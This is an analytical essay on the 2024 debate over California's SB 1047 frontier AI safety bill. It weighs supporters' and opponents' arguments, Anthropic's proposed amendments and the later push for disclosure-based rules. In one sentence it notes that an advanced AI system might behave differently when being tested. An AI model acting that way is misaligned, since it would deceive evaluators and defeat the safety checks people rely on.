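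The signatories wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm, and to put reasonable safeguards in place. Their opinion on feasibility carries weight because they knew the work and some of them were contradicting their own employers. It is a poor guide to what most AI staff thought, since the signatories were self-selected and made up a small part of the workforce.

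### Harm that damages cannot repair

Ordinary liability deters a company by making it pay after it has hurt someone. This works badly if the damage is more than the company can pay, as in the example of the $10 billion disaster, or if the harm is irreversible. Money cannot bring back the victims of an epidemic, and a developer cannot recall a model's weights once others have copied them. Supporters concluded that some duties must apply before anyone is harmed.

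They also worried about timing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that waiting for concrete harms "will almost certainly result in regulation being too late". Bengio and colleagues argued in the Science paper that the consequences of being unprepared would be far worse than those of preparing too early. Society took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, they wrote, and for AI "decades could be too long".

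This comparison of costs needs an estimate of how likely the danger is. Without one, a large enough imaginary disaster would justify any precaution. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that the bill wrote the precautionary principle into law by making developers guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. The objection had some merit against the early draft, but much less against the final bill, which required reasonable care.

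Bengio and colleagues proposed a way to legislate without knowing how fast AI will advance. Strict rules would take effect automatically when models reached certain capabilities, and would relax if progress slowed. SB 1047 only partly worked this way. Its duties began at fixed levels of computing power and cost, but the safeguards a developer needed depended on its test results. In May Wiener wrote that if models never became hazardous, developers would have "minimal obligations under this bill beyond testing". By August the bill also required yearly audits, even for harmless models.

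Compulsory insurance is another possible answer. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes that developers carry liability insurance, so that insurers would lose money if they underestimated the risk. The insurance would also help cover damages that a developer could not pay, up to the policy's limit. But compulsory insurance is itself a binding obligation, so the proposal challenges SB 1047's method rather than the case for mandatory rules.

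The fourth argument also weakens part of the first. Russell and colleagues relied on liability to make developers careful, but the threat of damages does least to prevent disasters that a developer could never pay for. The bill's main protection against those disasters would have been the duties that applied before release, such as testing and the written safety protocol.

### The comparison with drugs and aircraft

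A drug company must show that a medicine is safe before it can sell it, and aircraft manufacturers face similar rules. Supporters asked why developers of potentially catastrophic AI should not face them too. The four professors complained that such systems faced fewer regulations than "sandwich shops or hairdressers". They credited industry and government together with making aircraft and medicines remarkably safe, and cited Boeing as a warning against letting companies regulate themselves. Elon Musk made a similar argument when he endorsed SB 1047 on 26 August, though he described the decision as a "tough call". According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill*, he said he had advocated for over 20 years that AI be regulated like any other technology that poses a potential risk to the public.

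The comparison works only if people know how to test the product. Drug regulators and manufacturers broadly agree on what a clinical trial must measure, but no similar agreement existed for frontier models. Bengio and colleagues conceded that tests could sometimes reveal dangerous capabilities but "cannot reliably rule them out". A model that fails at a task in one test may succeed in a slightly different setting, or after its developer improves it. An advanced system might also behave differently when being tested. Lofgren saw the state of the science as a reason not to legislate yet and, Kohler reports, called the bill's requirements "premature".

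Bengio and colleagues argued that, because tests can miss dangers, a clean result does not prove that a model is safe, and the developer should carry the burden of proof. They recommended the safety case, a method from aviation, medical devices and defence software. A safety case is a structured argument made up of claims that evidence could disprove. It identifies the hazards, describes the safeguards and shows that the system will not cross certain red lines. The developer writes the case because it knows its system best. The government sets the acceptable level of risk, and experts and outside auditors examine the argument.

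Wiener gave Lofgren a more practical answer, pointing out that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology had already published draft guidance and that companies had agreed at Seoul to carry out tests. He wrote that if legislators waited until the standards were completely clear, they would never pass a law.

That is a good answer to the claim that developers could do nothing useful yet, but it does not settle what should happen when the evidence is inconclusive. A drug stays off the market until someone shows it is safe. If no available test can show that a powerful model is safe, the same rule would either keep every such model off the market or push officials to approve models on weak evidence.

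SB 1047 avoided this problem because it did not require approval, so those who compared AI with drugs were defending a weaker law than their comparison supports. Bengio wrote that "we cannot let corporations grade their own homework", but in the same article he described the bill's reliance on developers' own risk assessments as a sign of its light touch.

### The duty that already existed

California's existing duty of reasonable care covers AI developers, so anyone harmed by a model of any size can try to sue its developer. But courts had not settled what reasonable care meant for a company training a frontier model. Wiener argued that SB 1047 would help developers by clarifying their duties before a disaster, rather than leaving a judge to do so afterwards.

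In July Wiener went further and called the bill's liability "profoundly smaller and more narrow than existing law". He wrote that only the Attorney General could sue, and only if a catastrophe occurred. This was inaccurate because, as he had explained in May, the Attorney General could also block a release that posed an imminent threat. The bill's duties were also in addition to those under other laws, so developers could still have been sued under existing law as well as under the bill.

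It is also doubtful how much the bill would have clarified the law. Werbach, a Wharton School professor, at first found the bill's critics persuasive but came to support it after reading the text and following the amendments. Even so, he concedes in the second part of his essay *SB 1047: AI Safety Regulation Gets Real* that there are no "bright lines" for when a developer has done enough. A company could have learned from the bill that it had to test its model and write a protocol, but not how much testing would satisfy a court. The sixth argument establishes that the legal standard was familiar, but not that compliance would have been easy to judge in advance.

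### Supporters who wanted more

Some supporters thought SB 1047 required too little. The four professors called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They noted that it had no licensing system and no strict liability, under which a developer must pay for a catastrophe even if it took every reasonable precaution. Wiener had rejected both as too harsh, along with a right for any member of the public to sue. He reminded Lofgren that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had recommended that developers obtain a licence or clearance from the government. Saunders and Kokotajlo praised Anthropic for engaging with the bill but disagreed with some of the changes it had requested.

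Bengio, Hinton and Russell had co-written the Science paper, which goes much further than the bill they defended. Bengio and colleagues want governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it if worrying capabilities appear. Auditors would work on site from the start of a model's development, with access to its inner workings and permission to fine-tune it. The paper also calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. *Taking control* (2023) proposes a stricter arrangement, in which frontier AI progress takes place in a secure international facility that keeps the risk of human extinction below an acceptable level.

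Russell and colleagues acknowledged that SB 1047 would still have let companies decide alone whether to release a model, and would have held them accountable for the decision only if harm followed. Anyone who believes that a catastrophe could be irreversible and that a developer's own judgment is unreliable has reason to want a public authority to decide instead.

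## The innovation-first case against binding obligations

Opponents of SB 1047 did not want a public authority to decide on releases, and they thought even the bill's milder duties went too far. They included Google, Meta, OpenAI, Firefox developer Mozilla, the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and nine Democratic members of Congress from California. Most said they favoured some regulation of AI, but they took an innovation-first position on this kind of law, believing that the progress lost to binding duties on model developers would outweigh the gain in safety.

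Many of the opponents' letters predate the August 2024 amendments, so some of their complaints accurately describe an earlier draft but not the final bill.

### Regulating uses instead of models

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, compared AI to an electric motor in a commentary for Time. The same motor can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its maker cannot make it safe for every purpose. On this view, a legislature should regulate the uses of AI, as it would regulate bombs and dialysis machines, rather than the underlying technology.

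The trade association NetChoice (2024) published a joint letter whose main objection to SB 1047 was that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". The signatories accepted that supporters had amended the bill in good faith, but wrote that no amendment could fix this basic fault.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, argued in a letter to Senator Wiener on 2 August that federal law already makes it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction, develop bioweapons or carry out large cyberattacks. The firm also argued that American technology regulation usually begins when a product reaches consumers, and that even strict product liability applies only to companies that sell or distribute a defective product. SB 1047 would have put duties on developers even if they never released their models.

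There is a precedent for holding users responsible instead of companies. The Platformer article *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* compares the dispute to the 1990s dispute over online speech, which Congress settled with Section 230, a provision that shields internet companies from most lawsuits over what their users post.

The motor analogy has two weaknesses. American regulators do set rules for some engines, such as emission limits for truck engines, because the pollution comes from the engine whatever the truck is carrying. A motor also doesn't help its owner design the bomb, whereas the fear about frontier models is that they might supply the missing expertise. Rules on use work well for a hospital or a bank that a regulator can inspect, but badly against a terrorist who hides what he is doing. Still, the objection reflects a real disagreement about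 whether the law should regulate models or their uses. It does not depend on misreading the bill, and the August amendments did not address it.

### Open weights and other people's conduct

The disagreement is sharpest over open-weight models, because developers give up control of them on release. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, argued that a company can do little or nothing about a model once someone else has downloaded it, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*.

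Meta had the most at stake because it gave away the weights of its Llama models. In June its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to Wiener that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024) reports his argument that developers would be liable for scenarios they could not prevent and would therefore keep their models closed, leaving smaller companies with only a handful to choose from.

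Liability burdens developers that release model weights openly more than those that sell access. Suppose that misuse of a model exposes its developer to expected damages of $30 million a year. A company that sells access can raise its prices to cover the cost, and it can watch for suspicious customers and cut them off. A company that gives away the weights can't do either, so its cheapest way to avoid the damages is not to release the model.

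The loss would also affect start-ups and universities. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* points out that many start-ups use open-weight models because they cannot afford to train their own. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, was more worried about universities. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* quotes her as writing that open-source development is "vital to academia", which cannot advance without access to models and data.

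Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, told Roll Call (*Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024) that a developer who had tested a model properly might still be held responsible for harm after someone else modified it. He compared this to banning the production of raw materials because someone might make something dangerous from them. Mozilla still wanted some law. In August, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener that they shared the aim of responsible development but wanted changes to protect the open-source community.

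Wiener answered that he valued open models and had already changed the bill to accommodate them. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) mentions two such changes, which set a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning and limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer". The final text also required only reasonable care, which gave Surman's careful developer a defence.

But that defence has limits. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), which is generally critical of the bill's opponents, notes that people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If only a removable safeguard stopped a model from helping someone make a weapon, a jury might well find that releasing the weights was careless. The bill would therefore have discouraged open release of the most dangerous models, but not open release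 in general. Supporters could reply that this was its purpose, and that ordinary negligence law might lead to the same verdict.

Lofgren thought the evidence did not justify even that much. In her letter of 7 August to Wiener, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, she cited a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency. The report advised the government to monitor open-weight models in case risks emerged, but not to restrict them at that time. This advice supports her position on the models of 2024, but it is weaker support for her case against SB 1047, which applied only to models larger than any then known.

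### Vague duties and large legal departments

More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter from Y Combinator warning that the bill's "vague language" could "kill California tech", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). As examples of vague language, Andreessen Horowitz cited the term "reasonable assurance", which the draft left largely unexplained, and the definition of artificial intelligence, which relied on undefined words such as "outputs" and "influence". Courts could settle the meaning over the years, but developers would hold back in the meantime, just when AI was developing fastest.

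The later change to reasonable care answered only part of this complaint, since it still left open how much testing was enough.

This kind of uncertainty costs small companies proportionally more because much of the expense is fixed. If lawyers, auditors and record-keeping cost $4 million a year, that is 0.4% of a $1 billion budget but 4% of a $100 million budget. Andreessen Horowitz contrasted the "armies of lawyers" at large software companies with start-ups that must hire expensive outside counsel. It also predicted that these lawyers would tell their clients to list every conceivable risk, and cited research which found that, beyond a certain point, more financial disclosure makes analysts' decisions worse. The final bill still required a signed statement about possible critical harms, so this concern still applied after the August amendments.

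Exempting small companies does not fully solve the problem. After the amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) warned in a letter to Robert Rivas, the speaker of the California Assembly, that if only a few large companies had to comply, those companies could influence the regulators to protect their own power. Economists call this regulatory capture. Anna Eshoo, like Lofgren, was a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley. The two members wanted a way for small firms to comply safely with the same requirements as large ones.

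Wiener replied that the supposed beneficiaries did not want the bill. "The big tech companies have not been cheerleading for this bill", he told a town hall covered in Transformer's *Wiener*. This is good evidence that Google and Meta did not write the bill to suit themselves, but weaker evidence that it would not have helped them, because a company may dislike a cost that hurts its smaller rivals even more. The bill's thresholds are a better answer, since few small companies would have had to pay the cost at all.

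### Perjury, proof, kill switches and start-ups

Opponents sometimes objected to provisions that the bill did not contain. The Brookings article, published two days before the veto, discusses four such objections.

Y Combinator warned in a letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported. The bill did require a certificate under penalty of perjury at the time. But perjury in California requires wilfully stating something one knows to be false, so an honest failure to foresee misuse would not have counted. Andreessen Horowitz argued more carefully that executives would have to make uncertain judgments under threat of prosecution. The legislature settled the issue by removing the perjury provision in August.

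A second common claim was that developers would have to prove their models safe. Researchers at Caltech rightly called this "virtually impossible", but the draft at the time required reasonable assurance and expressly stated that certainty was not needed. Li similarly argued in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (2024) that developers would have to predict every possible use of a model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the bill covered a short list of critical harms and required only reasonable safeguards against them.

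The claim persisted even after the bill adopted a reasonable care standard. On 6 September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that it demanded "unrealistic guarantees" and imposed liability "regardless of culpability". By then developers would have had a defence if they had taken reasonable care, so culpability was central to the bill.

The critics had a better case against the "kill switch", their name for the requirement that developers be able to carry out a full shutdown. Li said it would destroy open-source AI, since nobody can switch off a model that other people have downloaded. Supporters answered that the duty covered only models under the developer's control. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection promised that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". But the definition in the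 committee's own analysis limited only derivatives to those under the developer's control, and listed "a covered model" without that limit. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out the same gap on 2 August, and Brookings accepts that the wording could have caused confusion. The final amendments added the missing words, so the objection was reasonable when Li and Andreessen Horowitz made it but no longer applied to the bill that Newsom vetoed.

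Lofgren also worried that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off at any moment. A business that rents access to a model on someone else's servers already runs that risk. SB 1047 might have increased it by letting a court order a shutdown at the Attorney General's request.

The fourth claim was that the bill applied to start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. But a company that modified a model took on a developer's duties only if its fine-tuning reached the compute threshold. The draft of 2 August had no minimum cost for fine-tuning, as the firm complained, but reaching the threshold would have cost many millions of dollars anyway. The firm also counted three existing models above the threshold, but it used the fine-tuning threshold instead of the higher one for new models.

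Andreessen Horowitz was right that the bill had no exemption for start-ups as such. The firm noted that several companies it funded had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. The bill's threshold was based on the computing cost of one model, not on money raised, but a start-up with enough funding could have reached that threshold. The risk to most other start-ups was indirect, since they might have lost access to open models or paid more for closed ones.

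These errors affected the politics. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and sided with Li and the members of Congress who opposed it, Fortune (2024) reported. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected in *Lies and deception* that she was relying on people who had made false claims about the bill.

### Speculative risks and missing tests

Todd O'Boyle of the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said that California was "passing laws based on science fiction fantasies" (Chamber of Progress' *CA Legislature Passes AI Bill* (2024)). Lofgren, who was more measured, wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. In a 15 August letter quoted by Roll Call, she and seven colleagues told Newsom that the bill was "skewed toward addressing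 extreme misuse scenarios". Experts were also divided. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed the bill, while Bengio and Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with him, supported it.

Meta added that the law would come before the science it needed. Sherman wrote that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety testing in the bill, and that governments and industry were still working out which ones to use. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) likewise calls the requirements premature.

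Meta's objection in June that nobody knew how to do the testing is hard to reconcile with its pledge in Seoul in May to set thresholds for intolerable risk and assess its models against them. The two positions are consistent only if a company can reasonably try out its own testing methods but should not face a lawsuit over them while they are so immature. That is a serious argument for mild penalties or a delayed start, but a weaker one against requiring companies to publish a plan.

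For biological and chemical weapons, Lofgren and Eshoo instead proposed federal rules to control the physical tools an attacker needs, since information alone does not make a weapon. Such controls would help whichever model the attacker used, including a foreign one. But they would do nothing against a cyberattack, which needs no rare materials, and a government can control laboratory supplies and still regulate models.

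Wiener told Lofgren that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their models, so the risks were not just his own speculation. He also denied that SB 1047 drew attention away from present-day problems. California's legislature was still considering some 30 AI bills, including several on deepfakes and discrimination, and did not expect any one of them to solve everything.

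### Congress or California

In OpenAI's letter of 21 August to Wiener, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, hardly disputed the duties themselves (OpenAI, 2024). He praised the bill's focus on safe development but argued that a state was the wrong government to impose such duties. He wrote that weapons of mass destruction are a matter of national security and that the experts work for federal agencies. If states competed for these few people, he argued, they would spread the expertise too thinly. He also warned of "a patchwork of state laws" and said that states should work on narrower matters such as bias in hiring, deepfakes and data centres.

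Lofgren and Eshoo reached the same conclusion, which was harder to dismiss because they had often sided with California, defending its privacy laws and clean-air rules against federal laws that would override them. They thought AI was different because the federal interest was substantial and only the federal government could negotiate rules with other countries. They also doubted that a state law would work, because if California stopped a developer from releasing a dangerous open model, someone could release it in another state and Californians could download it.

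Andreessen Horowitz also thought the bill might be unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reads the Commerce Clause as barring states from burdening interstate trade out of proportion to the local benefit. Wiener said the bill applied to any developer doing business in California. The firm replied that the draft contained no such condition, and that courts presume a state's laws apply only within its borders.

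Congress's record weakened the federal argument. Wiener told Lofgren that, apart from a law against TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation since the days of floppy disks. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, was surprised that members of a gridlocked Congress would obstruct a state that was ready to act (*Setting the Record Straight*). Existing federal policy was also insecure. Kwon cited President Biden's executive order, but Republicans had promised in their July platform to repeal it, as Wiener pointed out that summer.

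Kwon also listed three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. He said one would give the new US AI Safety Institute congressional backing, one would widen access to research computing, and one would fund AI education. He did not describe any of them as requiring OpenAI to test a model or follow a safety plan. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised any specific provision of SB 1047, according to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*.

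The patchwork of state laws was still a forecast in 2024, because no other state had passed a comparable law. State rules also conflict only when one requires what another forbids. If one state requires an incident report within 72 hours and another within 15 days, a company can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. But even without conflicts, fifty sets of audits and forms would be expensive, and the strictest state would in effect set policy for the whole country.

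### Leaving California, and losing to China

Google wrote that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, The Markup reported. Kwon predicted that engineers would leave the state, and Lofgren feared that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from Californians. She cited Meta, which had just decided not to release an advanced model in Europe because of the rules there.

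Wiener called the warning that companies would leave California "a tired argument". He recalled that people in the technology industry had said everyone would leave when the state passed its privacy law in 2018, and nobody did. That is only one case, and a privacy law does not determine whether a company may release its product. Moving would have helped a company only if Andreessen Horowitz was right about the bill's reach. Otherwise, the company would also have had to give up its Californian customers to escape the bill.

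Opponents also used competition with China to extend their case from the state's economy to national security. Andreessen Horowitz set up a campaign website claiming that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". Its letter said that this was the worst time for new burdens because Chinese companies were catching up rapidly. Lofgren and Eshoo believed that the United States was ahead but that its lead was "by no means guaranteed".

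This argument counts against SB 1047 only if the bill would have slowed American developers enough to matter. None of the three letters, from the investment firm, OpenAI and the two members of Congress, includes an estimate of the delay. Testing and audits might take weeks, while a company banned from releasing a model could lose its lead. The bill would also have helped American developers in one respect, because its security duties would have made it harder for a foreign intelligence service to steal their models.

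Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told The Markup that if the bill passed, open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. Three of the six best open models already came from China, according to a ranking he had helped to devise. He worried that developers around the world would build on Chinese models if American companies stopped giving theirs away. But Chinese companies had reached those positions in the ranking when no such law was in force in California.

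Open release also lets Chinese companies study and adapt American models. The opponents of SB 1047 disagreed on how to handle this. Meta and Mozilla wanted developers to remain free to publish their weights. Kwon, whose company sold access to closed models, wrote that the balance between open and closed release was linked to export controls and that federal authorities should set it.

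## The case for narrower rules first

Some people agreed with SB 1047's supporters that frontier developers needed a law, and with its opponents that nobody yet knew which precautions to require. They proposed starting with a narrower law that would require developers to publish their safety frameworks and be truthful about them, and would make developers liable if their own poor precautions contributed to a catastrophe. Stricter rules could follow once there was evidence of what worked. Anthropic made this case while the bill was before the legislature. Parts of it were developed both by a group of academics and by the experts Governor Newsom convened after his veto.

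### Learning before prescribing

Safety frameworks were new in 2024. Anthropic had adopted the industry's first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its leaders spent months drafting the policy, yet Anthropic (2024) told the California Assembly that applying it to a product launch had "uncovered many ambiguities". If a developer could not foresee how its own plan would work, a state agency that had never built a frontier model was unlikely to do better.

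A disclosure rule is meant to produce the missing knowledge about which safety practices work. Each developer publishes what it tests for, which results it would consider concerning and what it would then do. Outsiders compare the plans, and incidents show which tests failed to detect a problem. Legislators can then base requirements on practices that have worked.

Suppose that there are two possible safeguards, each costing $20 million a year. One prevents expected harm of $100 million a year and the other does nothing, but nobody knows which is which. A legislature can pick one now and keep it for five years, or require disclosure for two years and then mandate the right one. Even if developers use neither safeguard in the meantime, waiting comes out ahead:

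mandate one now: 5 × (50% × $100 million − $20 million) = $150 million

disclose for two years, then mandate: 3 × ($100 million − $20 million) = $240 million

If the evidence took four years to arrive, waiting would be worth only $80 million. The comparison also assumes that the first mandate cannot change. A legislature that picked a safeguard now and corrected any mistake after two years would gain $300 million, more than under either of the other options.

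The argument therefore depends on evidence arriving quickly and laws changing slowly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the second assumption in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), writing that legislation is much harder to change than a company's own policy. He warns that with a rigid list of requirements, 95% of compliance effort could go to items that matter very little, while the list misses some of the biggest risks.

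### What Anthropic asked California to change

Anthropic's letter of 23 July 2024 took the position "support if amended". The company did not believe that the private sector had adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, which put it closer to the bill's supporters than to most of the industry. But it wanted to reduce the bill to what it called the "safety core":

1. A company developing a model that cost more than $100 million to train would have to publish a safety and security protocol, but the state would not dictate what was in it.
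2. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if the company failed to write, publish or follow its protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk.
3. After a catastrophe, the quality of the protocol would help to determine whether the company had taken reasonable care. If defects in the protocol had materially contributed, the company could share liability even when someone else had carried out the attack.

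The third point conflicts with Andrew Ng's comparison of AI to an electric motor. Anthropic agreed that courts should not blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on a laptop, because the manufacturer could not have prevented it. But a developer can in principle train an AI model to refuse to help, so Anthropic thought developers had a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

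Anthropic hoped this approach would appeal to honest sceptics, who could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in but would risk liability if they were wrong. This freedom is also the approach's main weakness, because the threat of liability has the least effect on a developer that is sure no disaster will happen.

The company asked the legislature to remove or narrow much of the rest of the bill:

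- **The Frontier Model Division.** Its mandate was broad and vague, and its opinions or political agenda might end up harming start-ups as well as large developers.
- **Penalties for an inadequate protocol before any harm.** The state might simply be wrong about which measures prevent catastrophes.
- **Customer checks by cloud providers, and rules on uniform pricing.** The checks duplicated federal requirements, and the pricing rules had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.
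- **The 72-hour deadline for incident reports.** Anthropic wanted 15 days, so that the deadline would not distract the people dealing with the incident.
- **Whistleblower protection for contractors.** The wording seemed to include even food vendors. Anthropic wanted to protect only direct employees, and only when they reported false statements about the protocol or failures to follow it.
- **Deletion of a model's weights as a legal remedy.** A developer would instead keep a minimal number of copies under strict security.

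Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had suggested. It credited the legislature with abolishing the Frontier Model Division and greatly narrowing enforcement before harm occurs. It now believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain.

Anthropic's remaining worries were mostly that prescriptive rules might return. State officials might influence the content of protocols through their rules for auditors, who would have to check compliance even with the open-ended duty of reasonable care. The Attorney General might also overreach by seeking court orders before any harm had occurred. The legislature had not made the changes Anthropic wanted to the customer checks, the 72-hour deadline or the breadth of the whistleblower rules.

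Anthropic nevertheless saw very little downside in requiring developers to adopt a safety protocol and be honest about it. Some developers had no protocol, others had been vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its test results. Anthropic already had a protocol, so the requirement would have burdened it less than a rival without one, but the liability Anthropic proposed would have applied to it as well.

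In October 2024, a month after the veto, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months. It describes company frameworks as a "prototype" for regulation. Under these frameworks, if tests show that a model has reached a certain capability, stronger safeguards apply. A model that is clearly incapable of catastrophic harm passes the tests quickly and faces no further delay.

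By October Anthropic was more open to official standards. In July it had wanted the state to stay out of the content of protocols, but now it suggested that regulators might name the threats every plan must address, or even set the standards a plan must meet. It also rejected regulating only how AI is used, because companies sell general-purpose chatbots to the public.

### The call for evidence-based policy

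Five days before the veto, seventeen academics, including SB 1047 critics Fei-Fei Li and Ion Stoica, proposed what they called a third approach, between strong regulation and none. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024), they wrote that the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before legislators adopt "highly committal policy", but they did not define either phrase.

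They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They also proposed a blueprint that would match possible developments, such as a model gaining a specific dangerous capability, with policy responses. People who disagree about whether a development will happen may still agree on how to respond if it does.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that calls for more evidence have often served to delay regulation, as with tobacco and fossil fuels. They found the academics' milestones too vague for anyone to tell when researchers had met them. They also noted that five of the seventeen, including a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several AI firms, had company ties that the article did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to read the proposal carefully,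 but they do not refute it.

Casper and colleagues' more important contribution is to distinguish substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a release, while process regulation governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to assess risks and keep records. A lack of knowledge can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they argue that it is a reason to require record-keeping immediately, because the records supply the missing knowledge.

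They also explain why disclosure should be compulsory. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing because opposing lawyers may later use the documents in court. Under a voluntary system, a company that investigates a risk thoroughly may therefore be worse off than one that never looks. A legal duty to document risks makes it harder for companies to benefit from not investigating them.

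The two groups agreed on more than this dispute suggests. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues also favoured transparency requirements and incident reporting, but they wanted more research on which developers to cover and how much to require of them. Casper and colleagues thought the burden of some unnecessary paperwork was negligible compared with the benefit of acting sooner.

### What Newsom's expert group recommended

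Newsom asked Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to lead a study of how California should govern AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) appeared on 17 June 2025. The group took no position on any particular bill, but recommended a "trust but verify" approach. It also counted simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, noting that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that one would do extensive harm.

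The group's main reason for transparency was that developers know far more about their models than anyone else. In a 2024 index, 14 major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduced risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects after release. Tobacco companies had confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while telling the public the science was uncertain. Some commenters objected that AI companies already publish much more about safety than tobacco companies did. The group agreed that AI companies' motives might differ from tobacco companies', but thought outsiders should still be able to check their claims. It expected the cost to be low because companies already produce much of the information for internal use.

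Incident reporting covers problems that pre-release tests miss. Reports can reveal kinds of harm that no regulator thought to list, and can alert other developers whose models may have the same flaw. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues advised starting with a narrow list of harms, so that trivial reports would not bury serious ones, and widening it later. Under their proposal, reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. They warned that companies in other industries often fail to file even mandatory reports, and that an agency needs enough staff to investigate the reports it receives.

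Whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out of its published documents. Like the AI employees who published an open letter in June 2024, the group saw a gap in whistleblower laws because they mainly protect reports of illegal acts. It suggested that legislators consider protecting good-faith reports about a wider range of conduct, such as a developer ignoring its own safety policy. Covering contractors as well would improve accountability but cost more, and the group left that choice open.

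### Too weak, or a first step towards control

Safety advocates object that a company can comply with a disclosure rule by publishing a weak plan. For example, a developer could promise to run one test of whether its model can help with biological weapons, then let a vice president decide on release whatever the result. It would comply fully by publishing and following this plan. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that SB 53, the bill that later enacted much of the narrower approach in California, set no particular standard for developers' plans.

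Anthropic had conceded in August 2024 that transparency alone would leave companies facing only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval". It proposed adding liability or some other penalty for failure. The expert group relied more on outside checks and wanted legal protection for independent researchers, since many developers' terms of service prohibit the kind of testing that would expose a weak safeguard. Kohler and Klaus (2024) argued in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that independent assessment could also help flexible standards to develop. The objection is correct about disclosure on its own, but most advocates of narrower rules wanted more than that.

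Innovation-first critics worry, conversely, that disclosure will lead to control. The Assembly committee's July 2025 proposal to add annual audits to SB 53 from 2030 gives them some evidence, although the legislature dropped the audits before passing the bill. The Chamber of Progress opposed even this lighter bill. Narrowing SB 1047 had not won over every critic either. Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged that the August amendments made it clearer and more flexible, but still saw "substantial problems" in its basic design.

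Casper and colleagues accept that regulation can expand in this way, but reply that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not need protection from information. This answers the claim that disclosure inevitably leads to control well, but it is less reassuring to someone who expects officials to misread the evidence or keep rules that are no longer useful.

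### What would justify stricter rules

On this view, supporters of stricter rules need evidence both that models add serious danger, for instance by giving a novice much more help with a weapon than a search engine would, and that particular tests and safeguards work. Evidence of danger alone might justify stopping a release, but legislators still wouldn't know what to require in a detailed safety code. In August 2024 Anthropic thought best practice might be settled enough for prescriptive rules in as little as two to three years. Proof that developers were publishing empty plans or ignoring their own would also support stricter rules, because the narrower approach depends on companies taking their plans seriously.

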